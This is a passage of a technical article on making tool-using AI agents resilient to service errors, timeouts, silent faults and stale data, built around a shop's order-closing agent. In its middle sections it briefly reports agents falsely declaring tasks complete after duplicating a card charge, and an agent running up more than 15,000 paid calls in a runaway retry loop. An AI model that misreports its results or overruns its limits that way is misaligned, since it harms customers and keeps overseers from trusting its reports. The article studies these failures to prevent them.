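# Making AI agents robust to tool failures, delays, inconsistent data and changes made by others

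## How agents act on outside systems and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. The tools give it access to outside systems, such as files, databases, payment services and servers. These systems sometimes fail, respond slowly, return wrong data, or change because someone else is also working on them. When this happens, a resilient agent either still finishes the task correctly or stops without doing damage and tells someone the current state of the work.

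The example from here on is a shop's agent that closes orders. For each order, the agent charges the customer's card, updates the order record, books a shipment and sends a confirmation email. Each step is a request to a different service, and no common mechanism makes all four succeed or fail together. If the shipment booking fails, the agent has still charged the card and updated the order record.

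### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, called the harness, first builds a prompt from the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is text giving the tool's name and arguments. If the model requests a call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

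To close an order, for example, the model first requests a charge of €80. The harness sends that request to the payment service and adds the reply, "charge succeeded", to the model's context (the text the model can draw on at that moment). Based on this reply, the model requests an update to the order record, and the process repeats for each remaining step, ending with the email. The model never contacts the payment service directly, so its next decision doesn't account for anything that happens there but isn't added to the context.

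The loop can run for a long time. In *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, an example bug fix takes three rounds of tool calls and a closing message, while a complex task can chain dozens of calls. Bolin mentions hundreds of calls. Anthropic's software sets no limit on rounds or spending unless the developer adds one. The run ends when the model writes that it has finished, and nothing in the basic loop checks that message against the state of the outside systems.

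### Reads and writes

A tool call is either a read, which only fetches information, or a write, which changes the outside system. Agents increasingly have tools that can write. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Tools that directly modify an outside environment grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The shift is clear, although Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone then called the tool, and about 90% of the downloads were for software work.

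Mistakes in writes are more serious because writes take effect in the world. Someone can correct a chatbot's wrong sentence, but if an agent charges a card twice, a refund doesn't change the fact that the customer paid twice. A sent email can't be taken back at all. Such irreversible actions seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) put them at 0.8% of a sample of about a million tool calls. However, Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where a developer can usually restore an old version of a file. Irreversible actions are much more common in the shop, where one call in four is an email to a customer.

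For anyone who has to decide whether to repeat a write, it matters a great deal what a second execution would do. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, a study of several agents working on one system, separate writes that set a value regardless of what was there before from writes that build on the existing state. Setting an order's status to "paid" is of the first sort. Doing it twice leaves the record exactly as doing it once would, and engineers call such a write idempotent. Adding a charge is of the second sort, since each execution takes more money. With plain versions of the shop's four tools, the picture is this:

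| Write | If it runs twice | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the card | The customer pays twice | Refund the charge; both entries stay on the statement |
| Set the order to "paid" | Nothing further changes | Restore the old status, if nobody has acted on the new one |
| Book a shipment | Two parcels go out | Cancel before collection |
| Send the email | The customer gets two emails | Impossible; a correction can follow |

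The table describes particular tools, and its entries would differ for others. For instance, many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

### Kinds of fault

A fault here is any case where a tool or its data departs from normal behaviour. In the first case, the shipping service returns an error after the agent has charged the card. The agent at least has an error message to work from, but the customer has paid for a parcel that nobody has booked.

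A delay can be worse, because the agent may not know whether its request took effect. Suppose the agent requests the charge, and the harness stops waiting after thirty seconds and reports a timeout. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) points out that a timeout looks the same whether the service never ran the request, ran it and lost the reply, or is still working on it. The agent might therefore charge the customer twice if it retries, or never collect the payment if it doesn't.

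Data can also be inconsistent. Suppose the agent sets an order to "paid" and reads the record back to check, but the read goes to a copy of the database that lags a minute behind and still has "unpaid". An agent that trusts this result could charge the customer again. Problems can also occur when every tool works but a person changes something. For example, a support clerk might correct the delivery address after the agent has read the order but before it books the shipment. The agent still has the old address in its context (a stale view), so it sends the parcel there.

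These cases differ in whether the agent gets any warning. A reported error comes with an explicit message, while a silent fault looks like a successful call but returns content that is wrong, partial or outdated. *RITE* (2026), a test of e-commerce agents, includes several silent faults that could occur in the shop, such as a near-identical item in place of the right one, a shifted number and a stale value. A slow response gives no warning until a time limit expires and the agent receives a timeout error.

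Agents are much more likely to notice a failure when the tool returns an explicit error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected single faults into multi-step tasks and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates how well they detect wrong values, because the same agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. Kraishan tested six models, all smaller or older than today's best, so the gap may well be narrower now.

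Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as a brief overload, clears by itself, so waiting a little before trying again often helps. A persistent fault, such as an expired password or a field that the service's owner has renamed, remains however often the agent repeats the call. Intermittent faults fall between the two and come and go in bursts.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) examined 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Of the failures they could classify by type and duration, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed content returned without an error, and 9.7% were delays or missing responses. They classified 91.3% of these failures as permanent and under 1% as transient. Like them, I would not assume that live systems have the same split between permanent and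 transient failures, because developers report faults they can reproduce and few report a glitch that disappears a minute later.

### Rare faults over long runs

An agent that calls even a reliable tool often enough will eventually encounter a fault. If each call fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one fault in n calls is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 2% failure rate and 50 calls, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Closing a single order takes only four calls, so the probability is about 8%, but a shop that closes a thousand orders a day would still see faults in nearly eighty of them. For 95% of 50-call runs to be free of faults, the failure rate per call would have to be about 0.1%.

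A 2% failure rate for tool calls is a fair round number if it covers errors of every origin. For faults that come purely from outside, it may be far too high, or too low in a week when the payment company's service is unreliable. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment-banking work, the share of tool calls that returned a failure ranged from 2.3% with GPT-5.4 to 12% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 0.3% for file operations to 11.0% for terminal commands. Many such errors start with the agent. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), which examined agents building financial models, breaks down 2,009 errors from 23,186 calls. Most were bugs in code the agent had written or calls with a missing argument. Only four were faults in the tool layer, and another two were timeouts. Those agents worked largely with files and a command line, and an agent that depends on other companies'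 services will meet more outside faults.

The formula also assumes that calls fail independently, which isn't true during an outage. Suppose the payment service is down 2% of the time, for hours at a stretch, and a run makes all of its 50 calls to that service within ten minutes. The average number of failed calls per run is still one, but only about 2% of runs meet a fault, and in nearly all of those every call fails. If faults were independent, three attempts in a row would all fail only about eight times in a million, but during the outage they always do. The outage also blocks every other agent that uses the service at the same time, so their retries arrive together.

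### What agents change

Programmers have handled timeouts, outages and out-of-date copies of data for decades. But in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah et al. (2026) sort 385 real faults in agent systems into 34 types and argue that these systems fail differently from ordinary software. They attribute the difference to the language model at an agent's core, the state the agent carries through many rounds of its loop, and its use of outside tools in a changing environment.

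Unlike an ordinary program, an agent can sometimes handle errors that its programmer didn't foresee. For example, it can read an unfamiliar error message, work out that a field has been renamed and resend the request in the right form. In *BankerToolBench*, the agents recovered from most tool errors within the same run.

The same freedom lets an agent improvise badly. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, describes a case he attributes to a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An agent reconciling a financial firm's ledger found a corrupted empty value and called a formatting tool to handle the record, but the tool failed. The agent kept trying to force a correction and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. Churchill writes on a vendor's blog and his conclusion suits the vendor's sales, but the mechanism is clear. The loop had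 no limit, and the model kept generating new fixes to try. A conventional script might have crashed at the first bad record, which would have cost much less.

Agents also keep using old values. According to Lyu and colleagues, the result of a read stays in the agent's context, and the agent treats it as fixed until a new read or a notification replaces it. Ordinary programs can do this too, but a long agent run leaves more time for outside systems to change.

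Agents also don't behave the same way every time. When Kraishan ran the same model twice on the same task without a fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. So if one run with a fault ends differently from one run without, that difference alone is little evidence that the fault caused it.

A conventional program returns a status that its code computes, but an agent writes its own account of what it did, and that account can be wrong. In Li's experiments, which included some of the strongest models of September 2026, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an effect. Some of those agents had no way of knowing, because the network had delivered a single request twice and returned an ordinary success, but a duplicate such as a second card charge harms the customer either way.

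### Three aims

A resilient agent therefore has to reach the right end state, cause no unwanted extra effects, and report the outcome truthfully. Li scores these separately with three measures. The first records whether every required effect is in place at the end with no unrelated record damaged. The second is stricter and also requires that each effect happened no more often than it should have. The third records whether the agent declared success when the task had failed or a duplicate remained.

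An agent can reach the correct outcome by an unsafe path. Suppose it charges a customer €80 twice, notices, and refunds one charge. The final balance is right, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime. Li still counts this as a duplicate despite the refund. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also argues against judging agents by task success alone for this reason.

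The third aim matters most when the other two are in doubt. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) treats the gap between what happened at the target system and what the agent knows as a separate reliability problem. Suppose the charge times out and the agent cannot tell whether it went through. The agent could stop and report that the payment is uncertain and that it has booked no shipment. It has missed the first aim, because the order is still open, but a clerk with access to the payment records can quickly find out whether the payment went through. If the agent had written "order closed", nobody would have had a reason to check.

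## Recording what each tool guarantees and how it fails

The first step in making an agent resilient is to list every tool it can call and find out how each one behaves when something goes wrong. For each tool, this inventory records whether it writes, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it accepts an idempotency key. It also records how to check that a write took effect (a read-back), how long a completed write takes to show up in reads (the visibility lag), how to reverse the write, and who else changes the same data. The shop's inventory could look like this:

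| | Charge the card | Update the order record | Book a shipment | Send the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safe to repeat? | Only with the same key | Yes, unless someone has changed the status since | No | No |
| Accepts a key? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Read-back | Look up payments for the order | Read the record | List bookings for the order | Search the log of sent mail |
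| Visibility lag | Seconds | Up to a minute | Up to five minutes | About a minute |
| Reversal | Refund | Restore the old status | Cancel before collection | None |
| Who else writes? | Clerks issuing refunds | Clerks, warehouse software | Warehouse staff, the carrier | Clerks writing to customers |

These entries are made up, and real ones would depend on the shop's providers. The inventory should also include read-only tools, because the agent needs to know if its order lookup reads from a copy of the database that lags behind the original.

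A single label such as "risky" or "safe" can't replace these rows, because a tool's properties don't lie on one scale (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026, *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*). For example, two agents can each add one to a counter in either order and get the same total, but repeating an addition is unsafe. Deleting a record is safe to repeat, but it matters a lot whether another agent's edit comes before or after the deletion.

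Trofimov and Novikov also want to keep established properties separate from assumed and unknown ones. If the shop has sent the same charge twice to a test account and seen one payment, it has some evidence that the idempotency key works, but if it has only read the provider's documentation, the entry is an assumption. For unknown entries, *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) offers a cautious starting point, which is to treat outside systems as visible to everyone and as safe to retry only where the operation is idempotent. Unless the system can hold a change back before releasing it, undoing the change takes a second, compensating action.

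### What MCP lets a tool declare

Some of this information can come with the tool. An MCP server, the program that offers tools to an agent, can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains them and their defaults:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may do more than add things, for example delete or overwrite | True |
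| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties | True |

If a server gives no hints about a tool, the client (the part of the harness that connects to the server) should assume by default that the tool makes changes, may destroy something and isn't safe to repeat.

Accurate hints can still mislead. Charging a card, booking a shipment and sending an email add something without overwriting anything, so all three are non-destructive if the term is read literally. Setting the order status counts as destructive because it overwrites the old value. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would therefore ask before setting the order status, which is the shop's most easily reversed write, but not before sending the email.

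The hints also leave out most of the inventory. Trofimov and Novikov note that the hints have no place for an idempotency key, a way to check the outcome or a way to reverse the action. A tool that accepts a key can list it among its arguments, but each tool does this differently, so someone has to read the list.

Many servers give no hints. Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those published as packages to run locally, for *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*. Of the 2,766 tools on the servers that started, 58.8% had no hints. Trofimov and Novikov counted hints on 98,291 tools from remote servers and found none on 26.0%. One publisher supplied 45% of all the tools they counted and filled in every hint on each one. Without that publisher, the share with no hints was 47.2%.

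The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An untrusted server could label a tool read-only even though it deletes files, and a false "idempotent" hint on a payment tool could lead the harness to repeat a charge. Believing a warning is much less risky. If an unknown server labels a tool destructive, asking a person before the call does little harm even if the label is wrong.

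Even a correct warning has no effect if the software ignores it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 open-source programs and toolkits that run agents with MCP tools and found that 32 had no approval step by default. An operator can often switch one on, so the inventory should record whether it is on.

### How tools flag errors

MCP servers report failures in two ways. If the tool runs into a problem, such as a carrier rejecting a postcode, the server returns an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a text explanation. If the request is faulty, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error with a numeric code. Under the current specification, clients should pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself, and they may also pass on protocol errors.

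The documentation of the official TypeScript toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, goes further and describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees. This could cause trouble in the shop, because the specification also counts server errors as protocol errors. If the payment server fails partway through a charge and the harness doesn't pass the error to the agent, the agent has no basis for deciding what to do next. The developer should check how the harness handles each kind of error.

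The client produces some errors itself, such as a timeout error when it stops waiting for a response. Model Context Protocol (2026) asks developers to make these local errors clearly distinguishable from errors sent by the tool or server. If a payment service clearly refuses a request, usually no money has moved, but after a local timeout the payment may or may not have gone through.

The July 2026 revision of MCP made this more urgent for writes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client can no longer resume a response that breaks off partway and must resend the request under a new ID. The payment server can't use that ID to recognise the repeat, so the charge tool needs an idempotency key among its arguments.

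### What the error messages contain

Knowing that a call failed is only a start, since the agent also has to choose between correcting the request, waiting, trying another tool and stopping. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, tested how much help the replies give. He provoked 21 failures on ten public MCP servers, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending arguments of the wrong type. He then recorded what a program could learn from the typed fields alone, such as `isError` and the numeric codes, and what a reader of the text could add:

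| Information in the reply | Typed fields alone | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 |
| What sort of response is suitable | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs fixing | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when repeating is safe | 0 | 0 |

In three cases the typed fields looked like those of a success, and only the text showed the failure. The sample is small, and Mehan did all the coding himself. To avoid doing harm, he left out timeouts, rate limits and half-finished writes, where advice about retrying would matter most. The zero counts for typed fields should still hold more widely, because MCP has no standard field for the cause of a tool error or for whether a retry is safe.

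A language model can read the text of an error message, but a simple program in the harness will often struggle to interpret it. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) wrote rules that recognise common error wordings and add advice such as "retry" or "stop". They applied the rules to 1,176 explicit errors from ToolMaze, a test that injects tool failures. The rules gave the right advice for 29.8% of the errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest.

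Developers also run into failures that look like successes. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) sorted 833 fault reports from public projects into 27 groups in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*. The faults included success responses after a tool had failed, outdated content and calls that never ended. The 55 developers who answered their survey had met 20 of the 27 groups on average. These faults are clearly not rare, although only about 5% of those invited replied, and people with more trouble may have been keener to answer.

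The practical way to learn how a tool fails is to provoke failures before the agent goes live and save the replies. The shop could send the carrier's test system one booking with an impossible postcode, one with an expired password and one with a missing field. The shop would then record each reply in the inventory, along with what it means and what the agent should do about it.

### How often tools fail

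Most public data on failure rates show only whether a published server works at all. Of the 400 servers Afsar sampled, 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, 37.5% failed it and 13.3% needed credentials. Afsar tried each server once, so some of the failures may have been temporary. Trofimov and Novikov contacted 9,234 remote servers, of which 4,838 returned at least one tool and 4,318 failed to connect. A well-run payment service should do far better than a random entry in a public registry. Developers should still check that an unfamiliar server runs before building on it, and check again later.

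*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to normal use, giving 20 models 1,000 tasks on 36 live servers that returned real rate limits and temporary errors. An automated judge classified roughly 6,900 failed attempts and attributed 36.7% to tool use. Most of those were agent mistakes, such as choosing the wrong tool or calling none. Failure to recover from an error made up 10.3% of all failed attempts, ranging from 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 18.8% for GLM-4.7. These are shares of the agents' failures, so they don't show how often the tools failed. The failure rates per call in *BankerToolBench* don't show this either, because they include errors that the agent caused.

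The easiest reliability figure to find for a payment service or model provider is usually the uptime reported by the vendor. An uptime of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, but the vendor decides what counts as downtime, and slow or wrong answers may not count. The model provider deserves its own entry in the inventory because if its service fails just after the charge, the agent can't run to book the shipment.

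The shop's own logs will give the best figures, provided they separate the agent's mistakes from faults in the service. A short record without failures is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that fails independently on 1% of calls has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 calls without a failure. So after 300 clean calls, the shop can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but it can't yet claim a rate of 0.1%. Outages make even this too optimistic, since 300 calls on one good afternoon are almost no evidence of how the tool will perform next month.

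### Ranking the faults to prepare for

The inventory and logs will turn up more faults than anyone can prepare for at once. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends listing them in three categories, each with a named owner: failures of the services an agent depends on, breakdowns in coordination between agents, and disruptions of the business process. AWS says people most often miss the last category because every service still responds. For example, a manager at the shop might add an approval step for large orders without telling whoever maintains the agent.

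A simple way to rank the faults is to multiply how often each one occurs by the chance that it goes unnoticed and by the harm it then causes. The result is the expected harm from unnoticed faults. The frequencies and harms below are invented. The chances of going unnoticed are rough guesses, based where possible on how often Kraishan's agents missed explicit errors and wrong values, and how often Li's agents reported success despite a duplicate.

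| Fault | Cases per 1,000 orders | Harm per unnoticed case | Chance of going unnoticed | Expected cost per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk changes the address and the parcel goes to the old one | 3 | €40 | 0.9 | €108 |
| The agent charges twice after a timeout | 1 | €100 | 0.9 | €90 |
| The order lookup returns the wrong item | 2 | €50 | 0.4 | €40 |
| The shipping service returns an error after the charge | 10 | €20 | 0.1 | €20 |
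| The customer gets two emails | 5 | €1 | 0.9 | €4.50 |

The shipping error is by far the most frequent fault, but it ranks fourth because the agent usually notices it. Duplicate emails nearly always go unnoticed but do little harm. The inputs are guesses, and doubling or halving any one of them could swap the first two faults, but both would still rank above the rest. The shop should therefore start with changed addresses and double charges, even though neither is likely to stand out in its error log.

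The ranking leaves out the cost of faults that the agent notices, such as a clerk's time to rebook a failed shipment. It also averages over time, which hides faults that affect many orders at once. Suppose the carrier renames a field once a year and the repair takes a day. On average, this affects fewer than three orders per thousand, but they all fall on one day, when no parcel goes out. A fault like this also needs an estimate of what it would cost on its worst day.

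## Responding to errors that a tool reports

After an error message, an agent can repeat the call, correct it, use another tool, or stop and tell the user. The right choice depends mainly on what caused the error. Web services usually indicate the cause with a numeric status code and a short text. In the shop, the shipment booking could fail in four ways that each need a different response:

| Error | What it usually means | Response |
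|---|---|---|
| 503, service unavailable | The carrier's system is overloaded or restarting | Wait, then repeat the same call |
| Invalid argument: "postcode must contain a space" | The request is wrong, and the message explains why | Correct the postcode's format and call again |
| 410, endpoint retired | The carrier has permanently removed the web address that took bookings | Book through another tool, if the shop has one |
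| 403, permission denied | The agent's account may not book shipments | Stop and tell a clerk |

An agent can't always tell from the error code alone how to respond. A 404 ("not found") might mean that the tool no longer exists or that the agent mistyped an order number. Woo and colleagues classify errors such as a missing file as ambiguous, because the agent might need to try another path, run another command or report the problem to the user.

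Each response also has limits. The agent may add a missing space to a postcode, but it shouldn't invent a postcode to get past the check. It may switch to another carrier's tool only if the shop has approved that carrier. It can safely repeat reads and idempotent writes, but after a 503 on a card charge, it has to find out whether the charge went through before trying again.

### Backoff, retry budgets and circuit breakers

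An immediate retry often fails because the overload that caused the first error hasn't cleared. The usual solution is exponential backoff with jitter. The harness waits for a random time before each retry, and the upper limit on that time doubles after every failure:

wait = random(0, min(cap, base × 2^k))

Here k is 0 before the first retry, 1 before the second, and so on. The base is the upper limit for the first wait, and the cap is the highest value that limit can reach. With a base of 1 second and a cap of 20 seconds, the harness waits up to 1 second, then up to 2, 4, 8 and 16, and up to 20 for each wait after that. Three retries add 3.5 seconds of waiting on average and 7 at most.

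The randomness (jitter) spreads out retries when many callers fail at once. If 200 agents received a 503 at the same moment and each waited exactly one second, all 200 retries would reach the recovering service together. Some services return a wait time, especially when they rate-limit a caller, and the harness should then wait at least that long.

If each retry has a 50% chance of finding that a transient fault has cleared, the chance that at least one of three retries succeeds is 1 − 0.5^3, or 87.5%. A fourth retry raises this to about 94% and a fifth to 97%, so each one adds less while the wait grows. But in a ten-minute outage, every retry in the first seven seconds fails. The formula also applies only to transient faults, so if 40% of a tool's errors are transient, three retries resolve 35% of all its errors.

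Retries multiply when several layers of software make them. Suppose the carrier's code library makes three attempts per call, the harness runs the library up to three times, and the model requests the booking three times. One booking can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to a service that is already failing. The simplest fix is to allow retries in only one layer.

A retry budget limits the total number of retries across all calls. For instance, the shop could allow one retry for every ten ordinary requests to a service. If 1,000 bookings fail during an outage, retrying each one three times would bring the load to 4,000 requests, while the budget would limit it to 1,100. Each run also needs its own limit. The agent in Churchill's account made more than 15,000 paid calls over one corrupted value, and it would have stopped early if the harness had allowed only 20 attempts at a step.

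A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. Normally the harness passes requests through and counts the failures. After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker "opens", and the harness rejects new calls without sending them. A minute later, it lets one trial request through. If that succeeds, the harness resumes normal calls. If not, it waits another minute. The harness should count only errors that suggest an unhealthy service, such as 503s. If it also counted invalid arguments, one agent that kept sending them could cut off the tool for all the others.

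When the breaker rejects a call, the message to the model should state that the harness never sent the request. The agent can then safely assume that a blocked charge took no money, whereas after a timeout the charge may have gone through. If the breaker on the shipping service is open, the agent also has a good reason to hold new orders without charging any cards.

### Dividing the work between harness and model

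The harness should handle retries for transient errors, because it can wait between attempts and count them without calling the model or filling the context with failures. Models can also be bad at retrying. When Woo and colleagues left a transient error in the tool's reply, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, even though the tools were read-only and a retry carried no risk. For writes, the harness needs the inventory to determine which calls it can safely repeat.

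The other three responses usually need the model, since they depend on the task. A retry rule can't determine whether another carrier delivers to the customer's address or how to reword a rejected request. The harness should still enforce the limits on attempts and spending, because a model can lose count or ignore an instruction. When the harness stops retrying, it should give the model the error and a summary of its attempts, for example "503 after four attempts in six seconds". Otherwise the model may start another round of retries.

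Agent toolkits already include handlers for errors that tools report. According to an October 2026 survey by Woo and colleagues, a plugin for Google's agent toolkit retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance for the model, while OpenAI's toolkit turns a tool's exception into a message the model can read. They found no controlled evaluation of these handlers. A developer should therefore check what a toolkit retries by default, especially whether it retries writes, before adding another handler.

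### How well agents choose

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models respond suitably to tool faults. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either explicit or silent, and either transient or permanent. The explicit transient errors include 503 and 429 (too many requests), and the explicit permanent ones include 403 and 410. Some tasks offer no alternative to the failed tool, so the correct response to a permanent error is to stop. Others offer a direct substitute or a different chain of several tools.

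The researchers ran nine models with two prompts. The standard prompt didn't mention failures. The other warned that tools may fail, told the agent to check whether results were usable, and asked it to stop and report the failed step if no tool could complete it. These are the success rates of four of the models on explicit errors, in percent:

| Model | No fault | Transient, standard prompt | Transient, with warning | Permanent, standard prompt | Permanent, with warning |
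|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 27.0 | 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 65.3 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.8 | 68.0 | 71.3 | 34.8 | 46.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 44.3 | 22.8 | 25.3 |

With the warning, transient errors barely reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate, but permanent errors still cut it roughly in half. Across all nine models, agents with the warning recovered from 81% of explicit transient errors and 38% of permanent ones. An agent counted as recovering if it retried a transient fault, found another route, or stopped when no route existed. Agents did best when a direct substitute was available. They did worse when there was no alternative, and worse still as the alternatives became more complicated.

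The warning also reduced wasted calls. Zhu and colleagues measure recovery cost, the share of an agent's calls after a fault that exceed the minimum needed. It is 50% if the agent makes eight calls when four would have been enough, and 100% if the task fails. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on transient errors, the average recovery cost fell from 49% to 23% with the warning.

Adding a warning to the prompt is therefore an easy first step. But the clean runs used only the standard prompt, so the test doesn't show whether a warning makes agents doubt good results or stop too early. The test also used models older than the strongest ones now in use.

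ToolMaze's original scores may also understate the performance of models that often request several tool calls at once. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a flaw in the benchmark's agent loop. When a model requested several calls in one reply, the loop ran only the first but stored the whole reply, so the model later saw calls in its history that had never run.

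### Changing what the agent reads

Since a general warning helps, guidance about the particular error might help more. Woo and colleagues tested this and whether it matters where the guidance appears. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a tool's error arrives as a tool result, with restating the error in a note in a user turn, which normally contains the user's messages. They also varied whether the failed call stayed in the conversation and whether the note included a sentence of advice, such as that retrying the same call should work.

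The first two of the three studies covered 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Where the error appeared had a large effect. In the first experiment, five of the six models rarely chose the right action when the error stayed in the tool result. When it appeared in a note instead, those five chose the right action almost every time after transient and correctable errors. Adding advice to the tool result also helped, but four of the six models did better still when the same advice came in the note.

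Removing the failed call from the conversation was risky because models could then keep calling tools after errors they couldn't fix. With the call removed, Llama 3.1 8B kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when told "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed call was followed by a new user message. Llama 3.3 70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary error, 2% with the failed call removed, and 100% when the call stayed and a note followed it.

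The researchers therefore kept the failed call and put the note in a later user turn. On errors inserted into real coding sessions, this raised the share of correct next actions by 34 percentage points for both models they tested, to 56% and 58%. Those errors came from only six sessions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Their third study built the method into the software that runs the model, where it had to recognise errors by itself. On ToolMaze's explicit errors, success rose by 14.2 points with 7–8B models and by 10.5 points with 32–70B models. Most of the gain came from transient faults, where Qwen3 8B, for example, went from 3% to 43%. With permanent faults, an agent passed if it stopped, even if the task was unfinished. The method produced no measurable gain on Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's set of multi-step tasks, which scores the final state of the whole task.

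The software's rules gave correct advice for fewer than a third of ToolMaze's explicit errors, which probably limited the gain. When the researchers told the harness the exact kind of each injected fault, success rose by another 17 to 19 points, even though the advice appeared in the tool result, where it works less well. Knowing what an error means therefore seems to matter more than where the advice appears. The responses recorded in the shop's inventory can supply much of the information needed to interpret errors.

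The message can also name tools that the agent could use instead. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) attached a note, called a receipt, to tool results that broke an expected rule, for instance by containing a negative price. The receipt named the broken rule and listed tools that might help. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, receipts raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. In a follow-up with the two DeepSeek models, a receipt without the list of tools did no better than no receipt, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points.

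Panthi and Abdelfattah tested only silent faults, so the same gain may not appear with reported errors. Still, adding the alternatives to an error message takes little work. After a 410 from the carrier, the harness could add that the second carrier's booking tool is available for domestic parcels. The list should contain only tools that the agent is allowed to use for that purpose, because agents in the main experiment switched to a listed substitute after about half of the receipts.

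### Choosing the response by fixed rules

A harness can also choose the response itself. For *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built software that classifies each failure, picks a matching response and checks the result. It waits and retries after a timeout, repairs rejected arguments, and fetches new data when the old data is out of date. Every attempt, even a failed one, uses part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the software accepts a partial result, hands over to a person or ends the run.

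They compared this with simply retrying and with making a new plan after every failure, on 100 simulated tasks with injected faults. Overall, the targeted method completed 98.8% of runs, against 94.5% for retrying and 93.8% for replanning. The difference depended heavily on how many recovery attempts each method could make:

| Method | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
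| Retry only | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| New plan each time | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Targeted response | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |

With five attempts, plain retrying came within a percentage point of the targeted method. Careful diagnosis is therefore most valuable when attempts are slow, expensive or risky, as many writes are. In a separate experiment, removing the step that classified failures reduced the success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%, even though the software then made slightly more recovery attempts.

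This is weak evidence about real agents, because these runs used no language model. Suresh Babu and Agrawal also designed both the faults and the rules for handling them, so the rules fit the faults better than they would in a live system. In a small test with a live model, all three methods completed every task, which shows that the software can work with a model but not that targeted responses improve the outcome.

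### Training models to recover

A different approach is to train the model on failures so that it needs less help from the harness. For *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) inserted failures into records of agents using tools and had GPT-5 write the recovery steps. They trained four small open models on more than 50,000 of these records. While the trained agent ran, the system also matched each new error to the closest of at least 55 example failures and supplied the recovery action for that example.

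The results separate the effects of the training from those of the examples. The table gives the share of failures from which each model recovered, in percent:

| Model | No extra training | Trained on successful runs | Trained on recoveries | Trained on recoveries, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
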